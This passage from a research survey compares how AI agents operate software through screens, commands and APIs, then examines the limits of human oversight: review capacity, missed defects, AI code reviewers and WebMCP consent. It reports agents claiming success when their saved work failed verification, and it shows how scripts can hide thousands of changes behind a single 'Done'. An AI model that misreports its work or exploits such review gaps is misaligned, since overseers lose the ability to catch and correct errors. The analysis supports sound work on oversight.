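Wu and colleagues then built ANIS, a system that generates commands for a program already installed on a computer. It collects the operations the running program offers and has a language model write a command for each one. It runs each command, saves the file, reopens it and keeps the command only if the effect is still there. Where possible, it pairs a command that changes a property with one that reads it. ANIS groups the commands by the objects they affect, so an agent can look up the commands for maps, for example, without reading thousands of others.

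ANIS also looks for series of commands that recur in at least three requests and serve the same purpose, and turns each one into a single command. For example, one command replaced the five QGIS operations needed to create a page for printing and add a map, legend, scale bar and title.

On 368 tasks in eight programs, the results were:

| Interface | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tokens per task (DeepSeek) |
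|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own SDK | 68.5% | 61.4% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 15.8% | 67,000 |
| ANIS, basic commands | 72.3% | 64.9% | 22,600 |
| ANIS, with combined commands | 74.5% | 67.4% | 21,200 |

The basic commands raised success by less than four points but cut the number of tokens by about 73% compared with writing code with the SDK. Wu and colleagues didn't test a GUI agent, so their results don't show how many tokens commands save over using the screen. The token figures also leave out generating the commands, which took between 17 and 36 hours per program.

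The combined commands might have helped partly because ANIS derived them from attempts at the same tasks. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues derived them from 258 tasks and tried them on the other 110. The agent completed 67 of these with the combined commands and 64 with only the basic ones. The combined commands again did better, but a difference of three tasks is too small to establish a gain.

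In FreeCAD, however, generated commands did worse than the SDK. DeepSeek completed 77% of the tasks with ANIS and 97% with the SDK. Many FreeCAD operations work only after the user has prepared other objects, and ANIS sometimes discarded these operations because it had failed to set up the right conditions for testing them. CLI-Anything had far larger gaps in its command coverage. Wu and colleagues attribute 98.7% of its failures to missing commands, and Zhou and colleagues gave a similar explanation in their test.

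When Wu and colleagues told the agent not to use commands for reading the result, its success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%, and from 63% to 33% on spreadsheets. In one task, the agent had to turn a chair to face a table in Blender, a 3D graphics program. When it could read the chair's starting direction, it calculated the right angle. When it couldn't, it turned the chair 180 degrees and received a message that the command had succeeded, but the chair still faced the wrong way.

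A GUI agent would at least have received a picture of the chair. But access to the result doesn't guarantee a correct report, as the missing podcast file in Audacity shows. Wu and colleagues found 581 SDK attempts in which the agent reported success but the saved file failed the verifier. In 416 of them, the agent had separately read back its work first.

### From a wide gap to a narrow one

Two years earlier, agents did much better with APIs than with the interfaces made for people. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on WebArena. A browsing agent that worked from a text description of each page completed 14.8% of the tasks. An agent that called the websites' APIs from code completed 29.2%, and one that could do both completed 38.9%.

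In one task, two agents had to count the changes a particular programmer had made to a software project. The browsing agent scrolled through a long list of other people's changes, used up its 15 steps and answered zero. The API agent downloaded the list of changes and counted the matching entries with three lines of code.

By November 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found almost no gap in a different kind of task. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, argue that an agent trained to use a computer can also find its way around a physical scene, if software shows the scene on a screen and provides controls for it. They built such software for four competitions that involved navigating simulated buildings, marking objects in 3D scans and tracking objects in videos. For each, they compared an agent using mouse and keyboard with one calling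 the same operations through an API:

| Competition and task | API | Screen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLNVerse: follow directions through a building | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| DialNav: find a place by asking a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 | -4.0 |
| OpenSUN3D: mark the part of a 3D scan to use, such as a drawer handle | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| MeViSv2-Text: mark the objects described in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 | -1.2 |

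The scores run from 0 to 100 but measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row. Scores were slightly higher through the screen in two competitions and through the API in the other two.

Both interfaces offered the same operations, so this comparison avoids the main problem with CLI-Anything and comes closer to isolating the difference between clicking and calling operations directly. But Aggarwal and Welleck designed the windows for these tasks, with dedicated controls for moving, turning and selecting, whereas FreeCAD's menus have to serve every kind of design job. The small penalty they found could therefore be larger in crowded professional software. They also compared only scores, and acknowledge that one interface may still be more efficient.

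Aggarwal and Welleck cite two other studies, one of them their own, as evidence that the gap is narrowing. An early version of their study, *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025), had agents write software in Visual Studio Code, a code editor, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The agents had trouble locating things on the screen and left many of the editor's tools unused. They did much better when they could call the tools directly. The 2026 paper cites a later version to show that the gap narrows with successive generations of Claude.

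The other study is ApprenticeBench (2026), from the company NeoCognition. According to Aggarwal and Welleck, the strongest agents in it did at least as well through the screen as through APIs. The tasks and agents differ too much between these studies to say how fast the gap has narrowed, but the results all suggest that it has for strong models.

### Doing screen tasks without the screen

In May 2026, *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reported the reverse experiment, in which coding agents did a screen benchmark through the command line. The researchers installed Codex and Claude Code on the test computers of OSWorld-Verified and gave them the usual instructions. Unlike the agents in Zhou and colleagues' test, these had no special instructions for working through a program's windows and no set of packaged commands to stick to:

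| Model | Reported score by screen | Score by command line | After an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% | 68.5% |

The audit raised the command-line scores by about 18 points. The screen scores did not go through the same audit, so the true gap between the two could be wider than the remaining seven to ten points. Even by the unaudited command-line scores, agents can do about half of a well-known screen benchmark without the screen.

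Epoch AI estimated that about 15% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark need only a terminal, and that an agent could use scripts for much of the work in another 30%. If an agent is allowed to use a terminal, a high OSWorld score is therefore weak evidence that it can use windows and menus.

On phones, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found a large advantage for commands, but on 45 tasks chosen to favour them. All three command-line agents beat all three GUI agents and used about half as many steps. The largest differences came in tasks such as ranking or filtering many items, where a short script can process the whole list at once. On tasks involving several apps, no GUI agent succeeded more than 11% of the time, possibly because each screenshot showed only one app and the agent had to keep track of the others.

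The choice of models also favoured commands. The best command-line agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and completed 68.9% of the tasks, while the GUI agents used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In Zhou and colleagues' desktop test, open models completed 19% to 39% of tasks through the screen, compared with 49% to 59% for the leading companies' models. The phone test therefore supports using scripts for long lists, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be if the GUI agents used a stronger model.

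### Time and money

The evidence on speed is more consistent than the evidence on success. All three models that Zhou and colleagues tested with both the screen and commands were faster with commands, and the leading command-line agent was even faster when it had the commands it needed.

Direct evidence on tokens is much thinner. Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* compares two ways for an agent to operate one administration page. The agent needed 53 steps and 551,000 tokens through the screen, but only 8 calls and 12,000 tokens through an API. The ratio has two parts, the number of steps and the tokens per step:

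$$\frac{551{,}000}{12{,}000} = \frac{53}{8} \times \frac{10{,}400}{1{,}500} \approx 6.6 \times 6.9 \approx 46$$

The screen agent took almost seven times as many steps, and each step used almost seven times as many tokens. Reflex has a commercial interest in this result because its software generates such APIs. A test on a single page is also weak evidence about other software, and Reflex had changed the set-up to get the screen agent to work at all.

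Using an API does not always save tokens. The agent that failed to make the map in QGIS 3.10 used more tokens through the SDK than Reflex's agent used through the screen. The tasks and agents differ, but the example shows that a poorly designed API can cancel out the saving.

Two changes could make working through the screen faster or cheaper. One is sending actions in batches, as GPT-6 Astra does. On its low reasoning setting, it averaged 5.9 batches per OSWorld task in speed tests by Aggarwal and colleagues. The other is choosing a cheaper model. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra on its highest tested setting both scored 91.6% on the same tasks, but Gemini cost 11 cents per task and Astra cost 71 cents.

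Long tasks are still expensive. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 75.0% at $7.39 per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59.9% at $2.91, both with partial credit. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't run the same tasks with commands, so these prices for screen use don't show how much an API would save.

For strong models, using the screen no longer reduces success rates as sharply as it did in 2024, and it can be the better choice when the available commands are incomplete. It is still slower and probably uses many more tokens. A company that repeats one job thousands of times has good reason to build an API for it, while someone who needs a different program every day may do better with an agent that can use the screen.

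### Oversight was not part of the tests

These tests scored only the agents' results. None tested whether a person overseeing the work could notice a mistake, understand it and take over in time. An interface that raises an agent's score could make any of these steps harder or easier.

Zhu and Cai consider APIs the most legible interface for an agent's actions, partly because the service can identify the caller, reject a badly formed request and keep a record. These features do not establish how well people read the record.

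The failures above suggest that neither kind of record is reliably easier to check. A reviewer could have read the name "Planet" in the command the command-line agent used to add the sphere in FreeCAD, but would have needed to know about internal names to see a problem. A reviewer who watched the GUI agent open the export window for the podcast labels could reasonably have assumed that the file existed. With ANIS's combined command for a printed map, a reviewer has one line to read instead of five, but can't see four of the places where something could have gone wrong.

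Researchers could test this by planting the same mistakes in matched attempts through the screen and through commands, then measuring how many mistakes people catch and how long they take. They would need to run some attempts at full speed, because speed affects how long people have to step in. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the best command-line agent finished in well under half the time of the best GUI agent, so a person watching live would have had less than half as long to intervene.

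## Agent-written code and agent teams: when output exceeds review

A person watching an agent on the screen has to keep pace with it. Reviewing code allows more time, because an agent can submit a proposed change, called a pull request, and wait. Programmers can then read, comment on, edit and run the change before anyone merges it into the shared code. They reviewed each other's work this way long before agents, so they know the medium and have good tools for checking it. Code is therefore a favorable case for testing whether a shared medium is enough for oversight.

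### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than most companies would see.

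The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He et al. estimate that each developer's own use of AI explains about a 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, among both AI users and non-users, and how much of it was due to AI can't be determined from the data.

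Review did not keep up:

| | Before the increase | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The company's slowest pull requests took increasingly long during 2025, then sped up in 2026 because fewer changes went through careful human review, which remained slower than before.

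Open-source AI projects show a similar decline. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed pull requests from 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers wrote about a third as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, before coding agents were common. On changes with no detected AI use, the rate fell by about half. Some of the decline may reflect changes getting longer without getting more comments. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from accounts that merged 300 or more in a quarter, compared with about 80% of other changes without detected AI use. The share reviewed for such high-volume accounts was already only about 50% in early 2024.

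### What a stable revert rate shows

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly while human review declined. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the code than to add a new feature there. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because engineers would have reverted much more code if unread changes had been breaking the product every day.

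But the share of reverts can fall even as the team has more failed changes to deal with. At the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer produced 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests, so the share of reverts fell by about a fifth.

A revert also requires someone to notice a problem, trace it to a change and decide that undoing it is the best fix. Programmers often repair a bug with a new change instead, especially when other code depends on the original change. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. The company's data don't show whether these fixed old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

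Some damage takes longer than two weeks to appear. A function that duplicates an existing one works until someone changes one copy and forgets the other. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how easy the code was to maintain, and they don't rule out such damage. Their results show that the company could merge much more code with less human reading and no immediate rise in the share of changes it had to undo, but not that the remaining reviewers understood what they approved.

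### Missing defects in readable code

*Looks Fine to Me* tested that understanding directly. Each of its 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one written requirement. Participants could read, run and edit the code, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

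They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had checked something beyond the supplied tests. *Looks Fine to Me* reports that in 23 cases people made only general checks, such as running the example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they looked into a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of these 35 cases they failed to recognise what the evidence meant, and in four they recognised the defect but didn't fix it.

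One task was to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A charge of 50 followed by a refund of 50 would, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, the reviewer has to ask what could be wrong with this particular program. Participants who found the defects spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed them. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, and beginners fixed 17%.

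A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so this is weak evidence at most. The experimenters also planted the defects, and their difficulty varied widely: participants fixed 75% of those in the billing task and 8% in the hardest one. The overall rate of 39% is therefore a poor guide to how many bugs reviewers miss in ordinary work. The confidence ratings matter more, because a reviewer who feels sure has no reason to look for another five minutes.

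### What experienced developers do instead

Professional developers already ration their attention. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and split the work into small pieces they could test separately.

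The developers rarely watched the agent work. Small tasks finished quickly, so most waited for the result. When they stepped in halfway, they often failed to redirect the agent, and one developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. In a browser, by contrast, a person can often take over and just click the right button.

The developers' main check was reviewing the finished code, but they took several shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Some relied on passing tests. Others skimmed function names and the agent's summary of its changes, or trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," but they weren't able to judge what they had read.

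The shortcuts are understandable, because a developer who asks for one correction may have to reread the whole change in case the agent altered other parts. Some developers read every line when the code belonged to a larger system, but let agents run freely on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to read, but they did not measure how many mistakes the shortcuts let through. Their participants also gave agents fairly small tasks, and longer tasks are both harder to monitor and riskier to leave unmonitored.

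### One action, thousands of changes

Agents can do more than a person can review by packing more into each action. An agent connected to many tools usually receives a description of every tool, and the result of every call passes through the model. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* proposed that the agent write a program that makes the calls. In its example, an agent copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales database. With direct calls, the model has to process the transcript twice, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. With a program, the agent looks up only the tools it needs, and the transcript moves to the database without passing through the model. Anthropic reports that loading tool descriptions only when needed cuts the total from 150,000 tokens to 2,000.

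Coding agents could already work in much the same way through a shell. In *Code execution with MCP*, a short commentary on the proposal, Willison (2025) reports that he had stopped connecting coding agents to tools through MCP because command-line programs worked better.

The saving comes at a cost to anyone checking the work. Suppose a shop asks an agent to take customers off its mailing list if they haven't ordered since the start of 2024. The agent might write this short program, with invented tool names:

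```
customers = read_sheet("customers")        # 10,000 rows
for c in customers:
    if c["last_order"] < "2024-01-01":
        update_record(c["id"], mailing_list="no")
print("Done")
```

The program removes every new customer who has signed up but not yet ordered anything, because their date is blank and Python sorts blank text before any date. The code is easy to read and looks right. To notice the error from the code, a reviewer has to know both how Python compares text and that the sheet contains blanks.

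The trace shows one action and the result "Done", although the program may have changed thousands of records. The model has no better view, because the rows never passed through it. Anthropic presents this as an advantage for privacy, since customers' details can move between programs without entering the model's context. It also means that a reviewer can have everything the agent had and still be unable to tell what happened. One more line in the loop would help:

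```
        print(c["id"], "last order:", c["last_order"] or "(blank)")
```

A reader who sees "(blank)" a few times can find the mistake without understanding the program, and the list of customer numbers shows which records to restore.

### How much people can review

Adding agents is the other way to produce more output than a person can review. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). If all of them worked the whole time, that is roughly 20,000 agent-hours.

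Suppose $n$ agents each take $a$ actions an hour, and $m$ reviewers can each check $v$ actions an hour. While the agents are working, the share of actions that people can check is at most

$$s = \frac{m \times v}{n \times a}$$

or all of them, if the result is above 1.

The number of actions per hour varies a lot between tasks. In a test of AI code reviewers, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, found that half of Claude Opus 5's runs ended by the 35th turn, and that a review took just under ten minutes on average. That is roughly 200 turns an hour. Suppose the 950 agents worked at this rate and ten reviewers spent ten seconds on each action, or 360 actions an hour. The share is then

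$$s = \frac{10 \times 360}{950 \times 200} \approx 1.9\%$$

Checking every action as it happened would take 528 reviewers. These numbers only illustrate the scale, since nobody has published how many actions the search involved, and ten seconds is very little time to judge a step in a biology project. Under the same assumptions, one reviewer could check all of one agent's actions and have time left over.

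Scripts further reduce the share that reviewers can check. If each action were a program making 100 calls, reviewers checking individual calls at the same speed would get through about one in 5,300. If they read the programs instead, at a minute each, ten reviewers would cover 0.3% of them. They would learn what each program was meant to do, but not necessarily what it did.

The formula also fits the software company's data. Pull requests there grew by a factor of 3.1 and reviewers by a factor of 1.5. If each reviewer had kept commenting on the same number of pull requests, the share with comments would have fallen from 39% to 39% × 1.5 / 3.1, or about 19%. It actually fell to 21%. Each reviewer evidently did about as much careful reviewing as before, and the additional code mostly went without it.

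A company can raise $s$ by hiring more reviewers, slowing the agents down or helping each reviewer check more per hour. Most proposals would have people read only some of the agents' actions and would improve how those actions are chosen.

### Tests and checks of the result

A test takes seconds to run and can be repeated after every change. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a black box. That responsibility is demanding because tests can miss requirements. All the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* passed the supplied checks, and a person had to work out which requirement those checks had left untested. If the agent also writes the tests, they may omit the same case as the code.

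Reviewers who rely on tests still need a readable record of what each test covers, which requirements have no test, and whether the agent changed a test after its code failed that test. A summary such as "40 tests passed" doesn't include this information.

The effort of checking the result doesn't depend on the number of steps. The shop's manager could ignore the program and look at who is no longer on the mailing list. Even with several thousand removed names, sorting by last order date would put the blank dates together at the top. Finding the removed names requires a copy of the data from before the change or a log of each change, because the current mailing list only shows who is on it now.

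The record also has to cover changes that nobody asked for, such as deleted addresses, which a reviewer would not notice by looking at the mailing list. A pull request already shows such changes to the code, but not changes the agent made to a database while testing.

### Reading a sample

Reviewers who can read only a small share of the record can choose it at random. If a fraction $f$ of the items are faulty, the chance that a random sample of $k$ items contains at least one faulty item is

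$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

If one in ten of the customers the shop's program removed had a blank date, a sample of 20 would include at least one blank date 88% of the time.

Bodkin and colleagues apply this calculation to people's understanding. They propose that independent auditors select pieces of AI research work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If nobody adequately understands a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such case. If the share is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. A failed audit would halt the release of anything that depends on the work until the people responsible understood it adequately. No AI company has tried this yet, and auditors would learn little from a single failure about how common the problem is.

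Sampling works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. In the calculation with 950 agents, ten reviewers would read about 76,000 of the 4 million actions, which is plenty to estimate how often the agents make an ordinary mistake. If just four actions in the whole search did serious damage, a random sample of that size would include at least one of them only about 7% of the time, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

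Reviewers can improve their chances of catching harmful actions by looking first at those that are hard to undo or that touch sensitive data. To make this possible, the record has to label actions by their effects. It also has to be complete, since reviewers can't sample a step that the agent didn't log. Each entry needs enough context to make sense alone, because a reviewer who samples a line such as `print("Done")` can't tell from it what the agent did.

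### AI reviewers

AI reviewers can keep up with AI authors because a company can run as many as it is willing to pay for. To measure how many real bugs AI reviewers catch, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The AI reviewer received the project as it was at the time of the pull request and listed problems, most serious first.

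The best model, Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, at a cost of about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. The software company data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, before Opus 5 came out, so the company's AI reviewers were probably weaker than the best available now.

People and Claude Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs, but this figure depends on how Yang and colleagues built the test. Human reviewers had pointed out half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were missed and found later. Claude Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the missed bugs, which brings the combined figure to 82.1%. The test excludes bugs that nobody has found, so the true share that slips past both is unknown.

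AI reviewers scored up to 25.5% lower on two large private codebases. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. Large changes were also harder for AI reviewers, as they are for people. Some failures came from trusting a misleading description of the change or a wrong comment in the code, much as developers tend to trust the plan.

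A person who relies on an AI reviewer needs to be able to check its comments. Anyone who understands the task can test the comment "A charge of 50 and a refund of 50 gives a total of 50", but checking "The refund logic may be wrong" requires reading the code. The comments also don't identify bugs the reviewer missed. A person could check the reviewer's trace for files it never opened, but they would then have to read its record instead of the coding agent's.

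### Faster reading

Better displays are meant to raise $v$, the number of actions a reviewer can check in an hour. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that shows several agents' work side by side. A user can view one agent's work as a list of reasons and actions, a timeline, a terminal or a technical log, and interrupt the agent with a new instruction.

Eight people answered questions about long traces using AgentGUI and the standard display for the same agents. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the standard display. One participant's score of 50% with the standard display accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. Participants had to find specific facts, such as how long the agent had spent on a step or which files it had produced, and were told where to look. That is easier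 than noticing an unexpected mistake, which is what the tests of Magentic-UI's displays measured. In those tests, people checked faster but didn't catch more wrong answers.

If the whole gain carried over to real oversight, each reviewer could check 1.6 times as many actions. In the calculation above, ten reviewers would cover 3.1% of the agents' actions instead of 1.9%. That would be a worthwhile improvement for someone supervising two or three agents but would make little difference with 950.

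AgentGUI also has an AI manager that divides a task into requirements, checks the agent's trace and files for evidence of each, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. In 50 runs with a small model, one such audit raised the share of completed tasks from 44% to 78%. The gain shows that the manager can find unfinished work, but the experiment didn't test whether it can find errors, because the scorer checked only that the required files existed.

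A display can show only what the agent's software has recorded. AgentGUI could show when the shop's original program ran, how long it took and that it printed "Done". AgentGUI could show the blank dates only if the program had recorded them.

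## WebMCP and other proposals for serving people and agents together

Developers partly determine what an agent's record will contain when they choose which actions their software offers and what each action returns. They built most software only for people and other programs. Since 2025, researchers and browser makers have proposed several ways to adapt software to agents, but they disagree about whether people and agents should keep using the same interface.

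### The case for separate interfaces

*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents should not have to use websites the way people do. Screenshots leave out anything the page isn't displaying, such as the options in a closed menu. The DOM includes those options, but also much that an agent doesn't need. The largest DOMs can exceed a million tokens, so an agent that reads one at every step of a 20-step task would cost about $40 at $2 per million tokens. Websites' APIs are more compact but usually offer far fewer actions than the page does. They can also be less safe, because an agent with a powerful API key can bypass password prompts.

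Lù and colleagues propose an "agentic web interface" that would give the agent a compact description of the page and a set of actions that work the same way on every site. A site's owner might allow an agent more actions than its API offers but fewer than a person has. Agents could also wait in a queue so that they don't slow the site down for people.

A user could pause the agent and change the task, and the agent might need confirmation before deleting an account. Developers could also build a translator that turns each agent action into the matching action on the ordinary page, so the user would see the page change as the agent worked. Lù and colleagues leave this translator optional and deliberately offer no prototype.

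*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* goes further and proposes building software from "invocable capabilities", small self-contained functions that an agent can run reliably without a person. Developers would specify each function's inputs, outputs, side effects and possible errors, and no function would depend on what the screen shows. Screens would often become secondary interfaces for supervision, debugging and handling exceptions.

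Such functions could leave a more readable record, as `rename_track` would in Audacity. But people who open the screen only when something goes wrong will have little practice with it, so they will find it harder to do what participants in the Magentic-UI studies did and judge the agent's method against their own. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* acknowledges that many systems must serve both people and agents, and lists designing for both as an open problem.

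### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common format for offering tools to models. Connecting ten AI applications to ten services could take 100 separate pieces of software without such a format, but takes only 20 with MCP, one for each application and each service.

A service's developer writes a program called a server, which offers the tools. The AI application contains a client, which asks the server for its tools' names, descriptions and input schemas (the arguments each tool accepts). The application gives this list to the model. When the model asks to use a tool, the client sends the server a message such as this one:

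```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "getAvailability",
    "arguments": { "startDate": "2026-05-19",
                   "endDate": "2026-05-19" }
  }
}
```

The server runs the tool and sends back the result with the same `id`, so the client knows which request it answers.

MCP sets the format of the messages but leaves each developer to design the tools. Lù and colleagues give the example of reading a file from code-hosting services, where the GitHub tool requires an owner and a repository, while the GitLab tool may require a project number. They also argue that MCP suits web pages poorly because it doesn't keep track of the page's current state. For example, an agent that has already received a list of shoes has to request the whole list again to sort it by price.

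The person may see none of this, because an MCP server works without an open web page. Copes contrasts this with WebMCP, in which the agent uses the live page in the person's current tab (*How to add WebMCP tools to your website for AI agents*).

### How WebMCP works

WebMCP lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser while a person has the page open. The page registers each tool with a name, a description and an input schema, much as an MCP server does, and the browser passes the list of tools to the agent. When the agent calls a tool, the page's code runs it in the tab where the person is already signed in.

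*WebMCP updates clarifications and next steps* (Brosset, 2026) explains that the browser translates the page's tools into MCP's format when it communicates with an agent. The page itself does not use MCP, despite WebMCP's name.

A developer can create a tool either by writing a JavaScript function, which can do anything the page's code can do, or by adding a few attributes to an ordinary HTML form, which the browser then offers as a tool.

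*WebMCP*, which is still a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) Web Machine Learning Community Group, states that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the W3C standards track. The draft has changed often. In 2026 its editors removed several functions and moved the whole API to a different place in the browser, as Nabors (2026) recounts in *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents*.

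Websites can use WebMCP in Chrome through a public trial that began with version 149. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) schedules the trial through version 156 and estimates a full release in 157. Microsoft's *WebMCP* lists a trial in Edge that expires on 17 November 2026. The browser built into ChatGPT also supports WebMCP, according to Nabors. *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reports that Shopify and Cloudflare are adding it to their products. Apple's Safari team opposes the proposal. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was working with Google on changes to the API in October, according to *Incubation* (2026), the public record of a review by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG).

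### Booking a consultation

A demonstration page from Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* offers half-hour consultations. Suppose a person opens it and asks the browser's agent to book Tuesday at 2 p.m. The agent calls `getAvailability` for 19 May, and the page returns the free times. The developer has marked this tool as read-only, so the agent has little reason to ask permission, and the person may not see anything happen.

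If 2 p.m. is free, the agent calls `bookSlot` with the date, the time and the person's name and email address. What the person sees next depends on how the developer built that tool. As a form, it could look like this:

```
<form toolname="bookSlot"
      tooldescription="Reserve a 30-min consultation">
  <input type="date"  name="date"  required>
  <input type="time"  name="time"  required>
  <input              name="name"  required>
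  <input type="email" name="email" required>
  <button type="submit">Book</button>
</form>
```

The browser brings the form into focus and fills it in, as Klepper (2026) explains in *Declarative API*. By default, Chrome draws a dashed line around the form and another around the button. The person can read the entries, correct them and click "Book", or cancel. If they meant Tuesday 12 May, they can notice a wrong date before submitting the form. They consent by clicking the same button they would use without an agent.

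The attribute `toolautosubmit` removes that click by having the browser submit the form immediately. Google's own version of this form includes it.

The JavaScript version of `bookSlot` sends the booking directly and returns the result to the agent. Google's sample code for it doesn't change the page, so the person might first learn of the wrong date from a confirmation email. JavaScript tools run visibly only if the developer writes code that updates what the person sees, although according to Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site, tools run visibly on the page.

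Developers can also arrange for consent by adding `consequentialHint` to tools that book travel, transfer money or do something else that is hard to reverse, as the security guide from Chrome for Developers (2026) advises. The agent or browser can then ask the person before running the tool. Magentic-UI labels actions in a similar way, but in WebMCP the website supplies the label. A careless or dishonest developer can leave it out, and an agent could ignore it because it is only a hint.

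The draft also includes `requestUserInteraction()`, which lets a running tool ask the person a question. For example, if someone else had just taken the 2 p.m. slot, `bookSlot` could ask whether 2:30 would work. The people working on WebMCP are still discussing how websites, browsers and agents should share responsibility for consent.

All of these methods need a person who is paying attention. Google designed WebMCP mainly for use with a person present, but one of its engineers, Dominic Farolino, told the W3C TAG that the API cannot verify that anyone is there. In some of Google's examples, the person also watches less of what the agent does. Chrome for Developers' *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (2026) describes someone planning a trip to several cities who approves the finished itinerary "instead of watching an agent click through travel forms". This saves time, but it makes oversight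 depend heavily on one approval, and Hossain and colleagues found that people often approve unsafe requests.

### The dispute over describing a page twice

WebMCP's supporters argue mainly that tools save time and money. Farolino (2026) cites developers' tests in which agents were four to five times as fast with tools as when operating the page, and used a third to an eighth as many tokens. Another developer, Idan Levin, told W3C TAG that his company measured similar savings in its benchmark. These figures come from people who favour the proposal, but commands also saved time in the tests on desktop programs.

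In June 2026 the Safari team objected to WebMCP, arguing that if an agent can't work out how to use a page, the page's HTML or ARIA is inadequate and developers should fix that instead. ARIA is a set of labels that describe a page's elements to screen readers and other assistive software. Improving the HTML and ARIA would help everyone, a principle Grigsby (2026) endorses in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*. The team also doubted that tools would be as reliable as promised, because an agent still has to choose one from a description in ordinary language. In a passage Hidde quotes in *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, the team pointed out that WebMCP's own specification offers "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior."

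Farolino replied that many useful actions, such as filtering products or adding an overlay in a picture editor, don't fit into a form. He also pointed out that Apple's own assistant, Siri, operates Mac programs through App Intents, a set of explicit actions much like WebMCP's tools, even though those programs already describe their screens well to assistive software.

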